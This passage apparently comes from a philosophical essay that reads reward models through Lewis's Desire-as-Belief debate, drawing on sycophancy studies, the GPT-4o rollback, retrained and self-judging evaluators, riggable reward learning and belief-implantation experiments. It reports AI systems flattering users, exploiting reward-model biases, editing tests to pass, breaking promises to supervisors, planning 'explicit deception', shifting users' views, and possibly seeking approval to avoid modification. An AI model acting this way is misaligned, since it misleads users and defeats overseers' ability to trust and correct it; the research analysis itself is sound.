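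Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for agreement to the people who label the data. If the Bradley–Terry formula can represent these people's preferences exactly, a reward model trained on unlimited data favours agreement on average when they do, with their preferences measured in log odds. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, so on this account the reward model is right about what people approve of.

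Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they didn't ask people to judge the responses that the public reward models scored highly, so some of those scores may have been wrong about approval too. But an earlier study they cite found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

Their proposed remedy fits the same diagnosis. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example with a gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the policy's rate of agreement at 30%. If people really do prefer agreement, the penalty makes the score a worse forecast of what they will approve of. That would be a strange way to improve a belief about approval, but it is a sensible way to improve an aim. (It also requires some way to detect agreement with false beliefs, which a policy might learn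 to evade.)

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users.

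As far as we can tell, the ratings accurately reflected users' approval, since users in the trial liked the model, much as their ratings would have led us to expect. But the ratings were a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted, because its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. We can't be sure how much the ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

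OpenAI described the failure another way in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. On this description, the ratings accurately reflected what users liked at the time but not what they would like later. Whether the evaluator was mistaken then depends on whose approval, and at what time, we take it to predict. A thumbs-up is evidence of both immediate and later approval, but it records only the user's immediate reaction.

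### Treating a means as an end

People's choices also reflect what they expect to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A reward model that predicts her choice correctly gives vegetables the higher score either way. But if she eats them only for her health, an assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

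Marklund and colleagues show that this can have very bad results. In their simplest example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal. If the goal is worth 20 and the agent waits 100 steps on average before each new attempt, going through the full cycle earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose a learned reward gives the unpleasant state +1 because people readily choose it on the way to the goal. Under this learned reward, the cycle earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the unpleasant state earns 1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

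This case makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Even a Humean can call Alice's desire for vegetables mistaken if they are bad for her, because the desire rests on a belief about health. A reward model learned from her choices captures her preference but not the belief behind it. If the belief proved false, Alice would stop choosing vegetables, but a policy trained on the frozen score would keep serving them.

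### Beliefs that no longer change

A frozen reward model no longer changes to match the world, so we might think it is no longer a belief. Chen and Pan's frozen judge kept giving the new images high scores, however far they departed from the prompts.

The natural reply is that stubborn beliefs are still beliefs. A man may be sure that the corner shop sells butter, come home without any every week, and each time blame the time of day. We would still say that he believes it, though his belief is false and he ought to give it up. Direction of fit means that a belief should change when it disagrees with the world, but the belief may never change.

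But the stubborn man notices the empty shelf and has to explain it away, and a frozen network does nothing like this. A better comparison is someone with amnesia who can't form new memories and still thinks a shop is open years after it closed. If a friend corrects him, he accepts the correction and makes other plans, but an hour later he sets off for the shop again. He clearly has a false belief. The library search in the citation example would correct a frozen evaluator for only one response, in much the same way.

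An out-of-date bus timetable is false but has no beliefs, so falsity alone doesn't make something a belief. A Humean could say that a frozen reward model is like the timetable, something the developer consults because she wants good answers. The comparison is partly fair, but unlike a timetable, which covers only the buses printed on it, even a frozen reward model applies what it learned from old judgments to responses nobody has seen. That makes it more like a belief than a record, if only in the thin sense of a state that represents something and guides what happens next. But it represents approval, so the reward model isn't mistaken when a policy wins real approval with bad answers.

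## What changes when the evaluator is retrained, or is the policy itself?

A frozen evaluator keeps its errors because nothing that happens while the policy trains can correct them. Continuing to train the evaluator could correct them, but it also exposes it to the evidence that freezing excluded. Independence can then fail, because learning that the chatbot gave a response can change the credence that the response is good. Independence can also fail when the evaluator shares its parameters with the policy, or when an agent learns what to aim for while it acts.

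### Training the evaluator and the policy together

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model alongside a policy on mathematics problems. The reward model receives the problem, a reference answer and a response, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the response is to be correct. Each training step has two stages.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy is updated by GRPO, using the normalized advantages.
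2. A rule-based checker selects a response that matches the reference answer. A language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong. The Bradley–Terry loss then adjusts the reward model to widen the gap between the correct version and the wrong one. If no such pair is available, the reward model skips the problem.

In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 responses the checker accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, often because it could not find the answer in an unusual format. The reward model handles unusual formats better, so it scores the responses, while the checker supplies reliable training examples.

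With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, the average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows.

| Evaluator used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 42.2% |
| Retrained reward model | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model left the policy much worse than it was before training. In a run with a different policy, the frozen model's scores jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, just as accuracy collapsed. The retrained model's scores stayed at about 0.5. Retraining beat the rule-based checker by only about half a percentage point, so its main benefit was preventing the collapse.

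The retrained reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7%. Any improvement must therefore have been on responses the test didn't cover, presumably the new kinds the policy had started to write. Chen and Pan's frozen image judge also kept its score on old examples but failed on new ones.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why retraining helped. The wrong examples were correct answers rewritten to be wrong, not the responses that had fooled the reward model, so the updates never directly labelled an exploit as wrong. Comparing two nearly identical solutions may have taught the reward model to rely on the final answer instead of the style. It may also be that any evaluator that keeps changing is harder to exploit.

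*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to agents that carry out tasks over several rounds. Its critic develops along with the agent and is instructed to base its advice strictly on the task's official score.

### Corrected beliefs and new desires

Each update in Cooper produces a slightly different evaluator. We could describe this as one belief that keeps getting corrected or as a series of new desires. Which description fits depends on whether the labels measure the same thing before and after the update. In Cooper they do, because a correct response is always one that reaches the reference answer. If the old evaluator scored a wrong answer 0.9 and the new one scores it 0.2, the update corrected a mistake.

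If engineers instead retrained the evaluator on labels for politeness, the score of a curt but correct answer might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the old score wasn't mistaken. The evaluator would now predict politeness, and the policy would train towards a new aim. OpenAI's decision to add users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward was partly a change of this kind.

An update is harder to classify when the labellers' own standards drift. If they come to prefer shorter answers, the old and new scores are each right about what the labellers approved of at the time. One could say that each evaluator has its own Å, as in Hájek and Pettit's comparison of "good" to "now". This would block Lewis's proof, but then no update would ever correct an earlier score, because the two scores would be about different things.

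If Å does stay the same, Independence can fail. Take an evaluator with a credence of 0.8 that a certain answer to a problem is correct. Suppose that the policy falls back on this kind of answer when it can't solve a problem, so it gives the answer in 90% of cases where it is wrong but only 30% of cases where it is right. Given that the policy gave the answer, the credence that it is correct should be

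0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.57.

So C(Å) is 0.8 and C(Å given A) is 0.57. A frozen evaluator would keep scoring the answer at 0.8, while one retrained on a representative, labelled sample of the policy's answers would move towards 0.57. The retrained evaluator can't satisfy both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance, but its score still fits the weaker thesis that V(A) = C(Å given A).

Cooper's updates leave out most of this evidence. Every pair contains one correct and one incorrect version, so the reward model gets no information about how often the policy is right. Its parameters are fixed while it scores each batch, so Independence still holds within a batch. Any conflict with Lewis's assumptions can therefore arise only between batches.

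### A reward model inside the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty and rearranges it to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)) + β log Z.

Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels the last term and leaves a difference that depends only on the policy and the reference policy. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which we can compute by comparing the policy with the reference policy.

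In the sky example with β = 1, training raised the probability of the scattering answer from 0.30 to 0.63, which multiplied its odds by 4. This implies that people prefer it to the sea answer with probability 4/5.

DPO has no separate reward model, so a mismatch with people's choices changes the policy directly during training. The same policy both records what people prefer and guides what the model does, so correcting the record also changes the model's behavior.

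Changing the probability of a response therefore also changes its implicit reward. Suppose engineers later train the policy to imitate physics textbooks, and the probability of the scattering answer rises to 0.9. Its odds are then 21 times what they were under the original reference policy, which implies that people prefer it with probability 21/22, or 0.95, even though nobody has collected new evidence about what people prefer. With a separate frozen reward model, the figure would have stayed at 0.8.

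If the policy became certain to give either the scattering answer or the sea answer, the implied probability that people prefer that answer would rise to 1. An agent with these numbers as its credences would violate Independence about as badly as possible, because it would believe that whatever it was certain to do was the better option.

The implicit reward is a reasonable estimate of people's preferences only if preference training is all that has moved the policy away from the reference. Engineers who want to keep that estimate can save copies of the policy and the reference at the end of preference training and score responses with the saved pair, which again gives them a frozen, separate evaluator.

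### Policies that judge their own answers

Some developers now use the policy itself as an explicit judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek does this when training specialist models for different domains. The company says the network's reasoning makes the scores robust, and that a small but varied set of human annotations is enough.

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 writes several responses to a prompt and then, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs. It uses rubrics that cover the company's core values, rules against reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of task. The developers first train the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating it with K2's own responses to problems that a program can check, hoping this will also improve its judgment on problems that a program can't check. DeepSeek says explicitly that its judge and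 policy are the same network, but it is less clear whether K2's critic keeps separate parameters as training goes on.

Agnihotri and Kapoor write that neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. They add that Kimi K3, a later model, uses a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often only partly document their use of such criteria, so the details of these systems are uncertain.

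Having the policy judge its own answers could solve the problem of the invented reference, where the separate evaluator scored the response at 0.8 although the policy's credence that it was good was only 0.2. If the same network is the judge, it may be able to use the information behind that credence and score the response at 0.2. The response's desirability would then match the policy's belief about its goodness. This is closer to what Lewis's opponents had in mind than one network having the belief and another acting on it. The match isn't guaranteed, though, because a network can use information in one role but not in another.

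When the policy and the judge share parameters, learning a fact can change both the responses the network gives and the scores it assigns. Often both should change. If the network learns more physics, it should give the scattering answer more often and score it higher. This doesn't violate Independence, since the higher score comes from what the network learned about physics, not from its having given the answer. Independence fails if the judge scores an answer higher just because the policy is likely to give it.

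In an extreme case, the judge's credence that an answer is good always equals the policy's probability of giving it. Suppose the policy starts at 0.55 for the sea answer and 0.45 for the scattering answer. Engineers train it to the best policy for β = 1, using the logarithms of the credences as scores, then repeat the process with the new policy as the reference. Each round squares the odds, so the probability of the sea answer rises from 0.55 to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96. After four rounds, the network is almost certain of a false explanation, and almost certain that it is a good answer, without having received any evidence.

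Real judges should do better, because rubrics, human annotations and checkable problems supply outside evidence. Engineers could measure how much of the effect remains by having successive versions of the network score the same set of responses. If each version's scores shift in favour of the kind of response it tends to write, and labels don't support the shift, then the network is rating responses as better because they resemble its own.

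### Learning what a person wants

In these systems, the policy trains on the evaluator's score as if the score were what mattered. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an alternative in which the agent starts out uncertain about what matters and learns it while acting.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state of the world is s, the human's and the robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ is a fixed parameter that represents what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

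Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. So what the robot does depends heavily on its beliefs about what is good for the human. But its aim, to maximize the human's reward, stays fixed. This is the Humean picture, in which beliefs determine how to satisfy a fixed desire. If the robot sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee but not start wanting coffee itself.

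In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If it considers every value of θ equally likely, 90 of one kind are worth 45 on average and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. Now suppose the human makes two paperclips, and the robot assumes that the human made whichever item was worth more. It concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Since 90 paperclips are then worth 67.5 on average, it makes those instead.

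Independence fails for the human's actions. Before the human acts, the robot's credence that paperclips are worth more than staples is 0.5, and given that the human makes two paperclips, it is 1. Independence has to fail here, because the robot can learn from the human's choices only if they are evidence about what is good. But Independence holds for the robot's own actions. The robot already has all the information it bases its choice on, so making 90 paperclips gives it no further evidence about θ.

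None of this leads to Lewis's contradiction, because the robot calculates an action's expected reward, as in Broome's thesis that desire is expected goodness. It doesn't equate the action's desirability with an unconditional credence that the action is good.

The human also has a reason to choose actions for what they reveal. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, but making two paperclips leads the robot to produce 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2.

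### Learning processes that an agent can rig

The robot cannot change θ, which is fixed before the game begins. In practice, an agent may be able to affect the evidence it learns its aims from, or even the aims themselves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that rule out different kinds of interference.

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let P(R given h) be the probability that the learning process gives to a reward function R after that history. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule gives the probability of R in each possible environment μ, such that

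P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h),

where the sum is over the possible environments. In other words, the environment determines which reward function is right, and the history is only evidence about the environment.

The second condition is weaker. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h given π) × e(h)

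is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point in a history onwards. The sum here is over histories. An agent in an unriggable process can't expect its choices to shift the average result in one direction or another. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer as their aim. The banker's aim is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

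| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, with either equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, with either equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child picks an aim by picking a parent, and it will ask the mother even if asking her lowers its reward by 1 under either aim. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent avoided asking either. This left it half committed to the banker's aim, so it pursued money and expected a reward of 4.9. By the standard its mother would have given it, it got −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

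Unriggability has much the same form as Independence. If the chance of "banker" is the same whichever parent the child asks, then learning which parent it asked does not change the credence that the child will adopt the banker's aim. But Independence concerns evidence, while unriggability concerns causal influence, and there can be evidence without influence or influence without evidence.

A chess example shows that an agent can control its aim even when its choice gives no evidence about the reward. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and by default it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. The probability that its reward depends on white winning is 0.5 whatever it chooses, so its choice gives no evidence about which color's win will be rewarded, and the process is unriggable. Yet the agent completely controls whether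 it aims to win or to lose. It will choose to lose, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

An action can also be evidence about the answer without influencing it. When the parents agree, the child's question can't affect what they think. Suppose that 80% of children whose parents favour banking ask their mother, compared with 40% of other children. Learning that a child asked its mother then raises the credence that the answer will be "banker" from 0.5 to 0.67. Independence fails here, as it did for Aunt Agatha, whose death was evidence about the economy but had no effect on it. The formal model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out such evidence because it treats the agent's actions as free choices that reveal nothing about the environment.

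A frozen evaluator trivially satisfies both of their conditions, since it supplies the same reward function after every history. They conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which applies to evaluators that engineers retrain on feedback from the policy's users. Cooper is less exposed to rigging because the reference answers are fixed in advance, though the policy affects which of its responses become training examples. The policy also trains on its current score, not on the scores later versions of the evaluator will give, so it has less incentive to influence those versions than an agent that plans across the whole learning process.

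### When the AI changes what people approve of

An evaluator that learns from people can also change because the people have changed, and the AI may have changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three opportunities to show him conspiracy theories, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 it gets by leaving him alone.

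Independence clearly fails here. Let A be the proposition that the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, and Å the proposition that he will approve of this afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's credence in A is 0.1, and that her credence in Å is 0.98 given A and 0.02 otherwise. Her overall credence in Å is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116, far below 0.98. This time A is both evidence for Å and a cause of it, because showing Bob the theories makes him approve.

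The case is also a problem for Desire-as-Conditional-Belief, the thesis that Lewis's proof does not refute. Under this thesis, the desirability of an outcome is calculated on the assumption that it happens, so if we read Å as Bob's later approval, the conspiracy theories get a desirability of 0.98. An evaluator that accurately predicts people's later approval will therefore favour responses that win people over, by whatever means. A defender can reply that Å should be about goodness and not Bob's later approval, but reward models learn from approval.

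Freezing the evaluator before Bob meets the system would avoid this, because the system would still be judged by his original preferences and would not try to change them. But freezing would also preserve preferences that deserve to change. If engineers built the evaluator when Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he ever lost interest, it would try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodic retraining might not help, because each time the engineers asked Bob, he would still be a conspiracy theorist and ask for more.

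So freezing an evaluator protects it from bad influence but also prevents it from being corrected. This tradeoff is easiest to avoid when the policy can't affect the evidence that would correct the evaluator. For example, the frozen judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested was overconfident on hard math problems. In their other tests, about a hundred labels were enough to calibrate it well. A similar number of hard problems with known answers might have fixed the overconfidence, and the policy couldn't have changed the correct answers.

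We have no independent standard for what Bob should approve of. One proposal, which Armstrong and colleagues put in general form, is to use the verdict people would have given if the AI had never been switched on. If we could estimate that verdict, a system would gain nothing by changing Bob's views. But if Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, that verdict would favour conspiracy theories, and a chatbot that talked him out of them would get a low score for it.

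## Do trained policies act on their own beliefs about what the evaluator approves?

A policy can have true or false beliefs about what its evaluator approves of. Observing a policy during training rarely shows whether it acts on these beliefs, because policies with different aims can give the same responses. But if researchers change only the belief and the behaviour changes with it, the policy was probably acting on the belief. Two groups have tried this by training models on invented documents about what evaluators like.

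### Changing a belief about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the evaluator a "grader", whether it grades the model in tests or monitors it in deployment. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

To change such a belief, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned their models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if the grader had a certain preference. They didn't just state the preference in the prompt because a model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that even models trained to accept facts from the prompt gave them up more easily under repeated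 challenge than models fine-tuned on a single fact. The invented documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, because a model could have imitated those responses.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this method produces beliefs or just a habit of repeating claims. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, for example, should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should defend it in an argument. The implanted facts often passed such tests, and inside the network they often looked like facts the model had learned normally. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much more fragile, but a claim about which quotation marks a grader prefers doesn't contradict basic knowledge.

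Changing one belief can also change others. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model started using them because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with EU law. Similarly, a model that learns its grader likes list comprehensions might use them because it infers that users like them too.

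The researchers solved this by setting the grader against another party. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f and the other party prefers its opposite, and the second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is then

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the other party's preference.

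Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation on three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three parties. When they set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority it had read about. The rise was clear on some tests but uncertain on others, and on one test the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

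They also tried a feature that matters more than quotation marks. In one test, the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted tool, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Grader gap |
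|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences between percentages can mislead when a rate is near 0% or 100%, so the researchers prefer to measure style gaps in log odds. On that scale, the promise-breaking gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

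The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate as this 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it much more. We would expect this if the late checkpoint had assumed all along that finishing the task was what counted.

To check that the gap measures what it is supposed to, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack and that had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. The average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. It was 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger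 gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than test editing.

This check assumes that reward hackers care more about graders. That is plausible, but it could be false of a model that had learned only the hack itself. So Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and this version had learned its new aim least well.

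### Acting on preferences that training never rewarded

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues had published earlier that year. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One of these, according to the documents, is that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

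They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. For each prompt, they generated several responses, and another language model counted how many of the relevant biases each response exploited. They used DPO to make the responses with the highest counts more likely and those with the lowest counts less likely. They held out five biases by removing every training example in which their classifier found one of them relevant or exploited.

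After DPO, the model also exploited the held-out biases more often. This is easier to explain if the documents taught the model what reward models score highly and DPO taught it to act on that information. A new employee praised for following most of a memo about the boss's tastes may likewise start following the rest unprompted. If training had only strengthened particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, it would have had no obvious effect on habits it never rewarded.

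Training the model only to imitate the high-scoring responses increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the response didn't exploit it, so imitating them taught the model to ignore those biases. DPO would be less affected, because it trains the model on the difference between two responses, and both would usually have ignored the held-out bias.

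It is less clear that the model was responding to reward models in particular. It might have learned to follow any odd preference it had read about, regardless of whose it was. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by giving the model news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the Llama model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences grew only slightly, and the increase could easily have been chance. In the earlier model, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the tendency grew by 11 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can act on information about an evaluator without being rewarded for that specific behaviour, but the contrastive experiment is better evidence that the policy is responding to the evaluator's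 approval.

### A desire for approval and a belief about how to get it

Both results fit the Humean view well. Suppose a policy values the grader's approval at g and the leadership's approval at d. After fine-tuning, its credence is 0.9 that the grader likes list comprehensions and the leadership doesn't, and 0.1 that it is the other way round. Then

V(list comprehensions) = 0.9g + 0.1d, and V(loops) = 0.1g + 0.9d.

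Let g be how much the policy cares about the grader, and d how much it cares about the other party. For the copy that learned that the grader likes list comprehensions, using them is better by 0.8(g − d). For the copy that learned the reverse, using loops is better by the same amount. If g is 3 and d is 1, each copy prefers what it believes the grader likes by 1.6. If g and d are equal, the gap is zero, even if the policy cares a great deal about both. The grader gap therefore measures how much more the policy cares about the grader than about the other party, not how much it cares about either.

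In this model, the documents change the credences and reinforcement learning changes g and d. The o3 results seem to separate these effects. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly what the grader preferred, all four checkpoints recalled the answer almost perfectly, yet the later ones acted on it much more. If the checkpoints have the same belief but it affects their behavior to different degrees, something else must explain the difference, and a Humean would naturally say it is the strength of a desire.

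A model can also recall a fact when asked but not while working on a task. The late checkpoint's reasoning did mention the documents' claims more often than the early one's, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew. But on the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most about 1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the comparison rests on little data.

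A better anti-Humean reply is that training may have changed a belief nobody measured, that satisfying the grader is the right thing to do. A policy with that belief would also follow whatever preferences the documents attributed to the grader. In one transcript selected by the researchers, an o3 checkpoint named evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above users' instructions. We could read that as a report of what the model wants or as a judgment about what it ought to do. In another, the late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. This counts slightly against the anti-Humean reply, but a model can call something deception without judging it wrong.

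Even if the Humean is right that the policy has a desire, it may not want approval for its own sake. It might want approval only to avoid being modified, in which case g isn't basic. If avoiding modification is worth 10 to the policy, and approval raises its credence that it will avoid modification by 0.3, then g is 3. Convincing the policy that approval has no effect on modification would reduce g to 0, whereas a policy that wanted approval for its own sake would keep seeking it. Højmark and colleagues didn't try to separate these cases, and their definition of reward-seeking covers both.

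Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other desires that a policy might have. It might want a high score for the whole task, or it might want each single action to be reinforced. If training gives one score at the end of the task, as it usually does for language models, these two desires lead to the same behaviour. A third policy might want to be the version that the developer deploys, and would give up some reward for that. All three would often side with the grader in experiments like these.

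These results suggest that the policy has a general tendency to do whatever it believes its evaluator approves of. The models acted on preferences that the researchers had made up, and in the replication no reward model with the 52 biases ever existed. A policy that had only absorbed its evaluator's scores would have little reason to change its quotation marks after reading about a fictional grader. Neither experiment shows that the policy contains a copy of the reward model, though it could also have absorbed some of the evaluator's scores, which the experiments were not designed to detect.

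This bears on the earlier question of whose desire the reward model is. If the desire is the policy's desire for approval, the reward model is something the policy has beliefs about, as an employee has beliefs about the boss.

### Testing whether a belief about goodness can motivate by itself

Both experiments changed beliefs about approval. To test the anti-Humean view, researchers would have to change a model's belief about what is good without changing its beliefs about approval. They could give one copy of the model documents implying that keeping promises to automated supervisors is good because it protects people, and give another copy documents implying that it is bad. Both sets would have to contain the same information about what graders, users and developers want, and neither could describe how AI models behave.

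If the first copy then kept more promises, this would show that beliefs about goodness can affect behaviour, but a Humean could explain it by a background desire to do good. To test that explanation, researchers could train the model with examples until the difference in behaviour disappeared, then check whether it still believed that keeping promises was good. If motivation and belief are separate, it should be possible to remove the motivation and leave the belief intact, but if the belief motivates by itself, weakening the motivation should weaken the belief too. The anti-Humean view would also gain support if equally confident beliefs about goodness had equal effects in models with very different training. Beliefs about the grader did not have equal effects across the o3 checkpoints.

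Some existing work comes close to the first half of this test. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on documents that associated compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on example questions and answers. But the documents also said that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures, so the model may have been acting to match a description of itself. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If the model still believed that compassion was good, a Humean could say it had lost only the desire. If the belief had faded too, the result would fit either view.

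*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models chose crews for fictional trading ships, either by following a charter of egalitarian rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and then on 8,192 example choices in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, trained with 164 of those examples replaced by ones that put profit over the charter, followed it 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate.

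This resembles someone who sincerely agrees that they ought to do something but feels no motivation to do it. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew. If endorsing the charter expresses a belief that following it is good, the belief stayed the same while the motivation almost vanished, which would count against Desire-as-Belief.

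An anti-Humean can question whether the model believed that the charter's requirements were good. The charter is a set of rules for an imaginary trade, and the model could know what it requires without believing this. The endorsements may also have been a way of talking that the model picked up from the documents.

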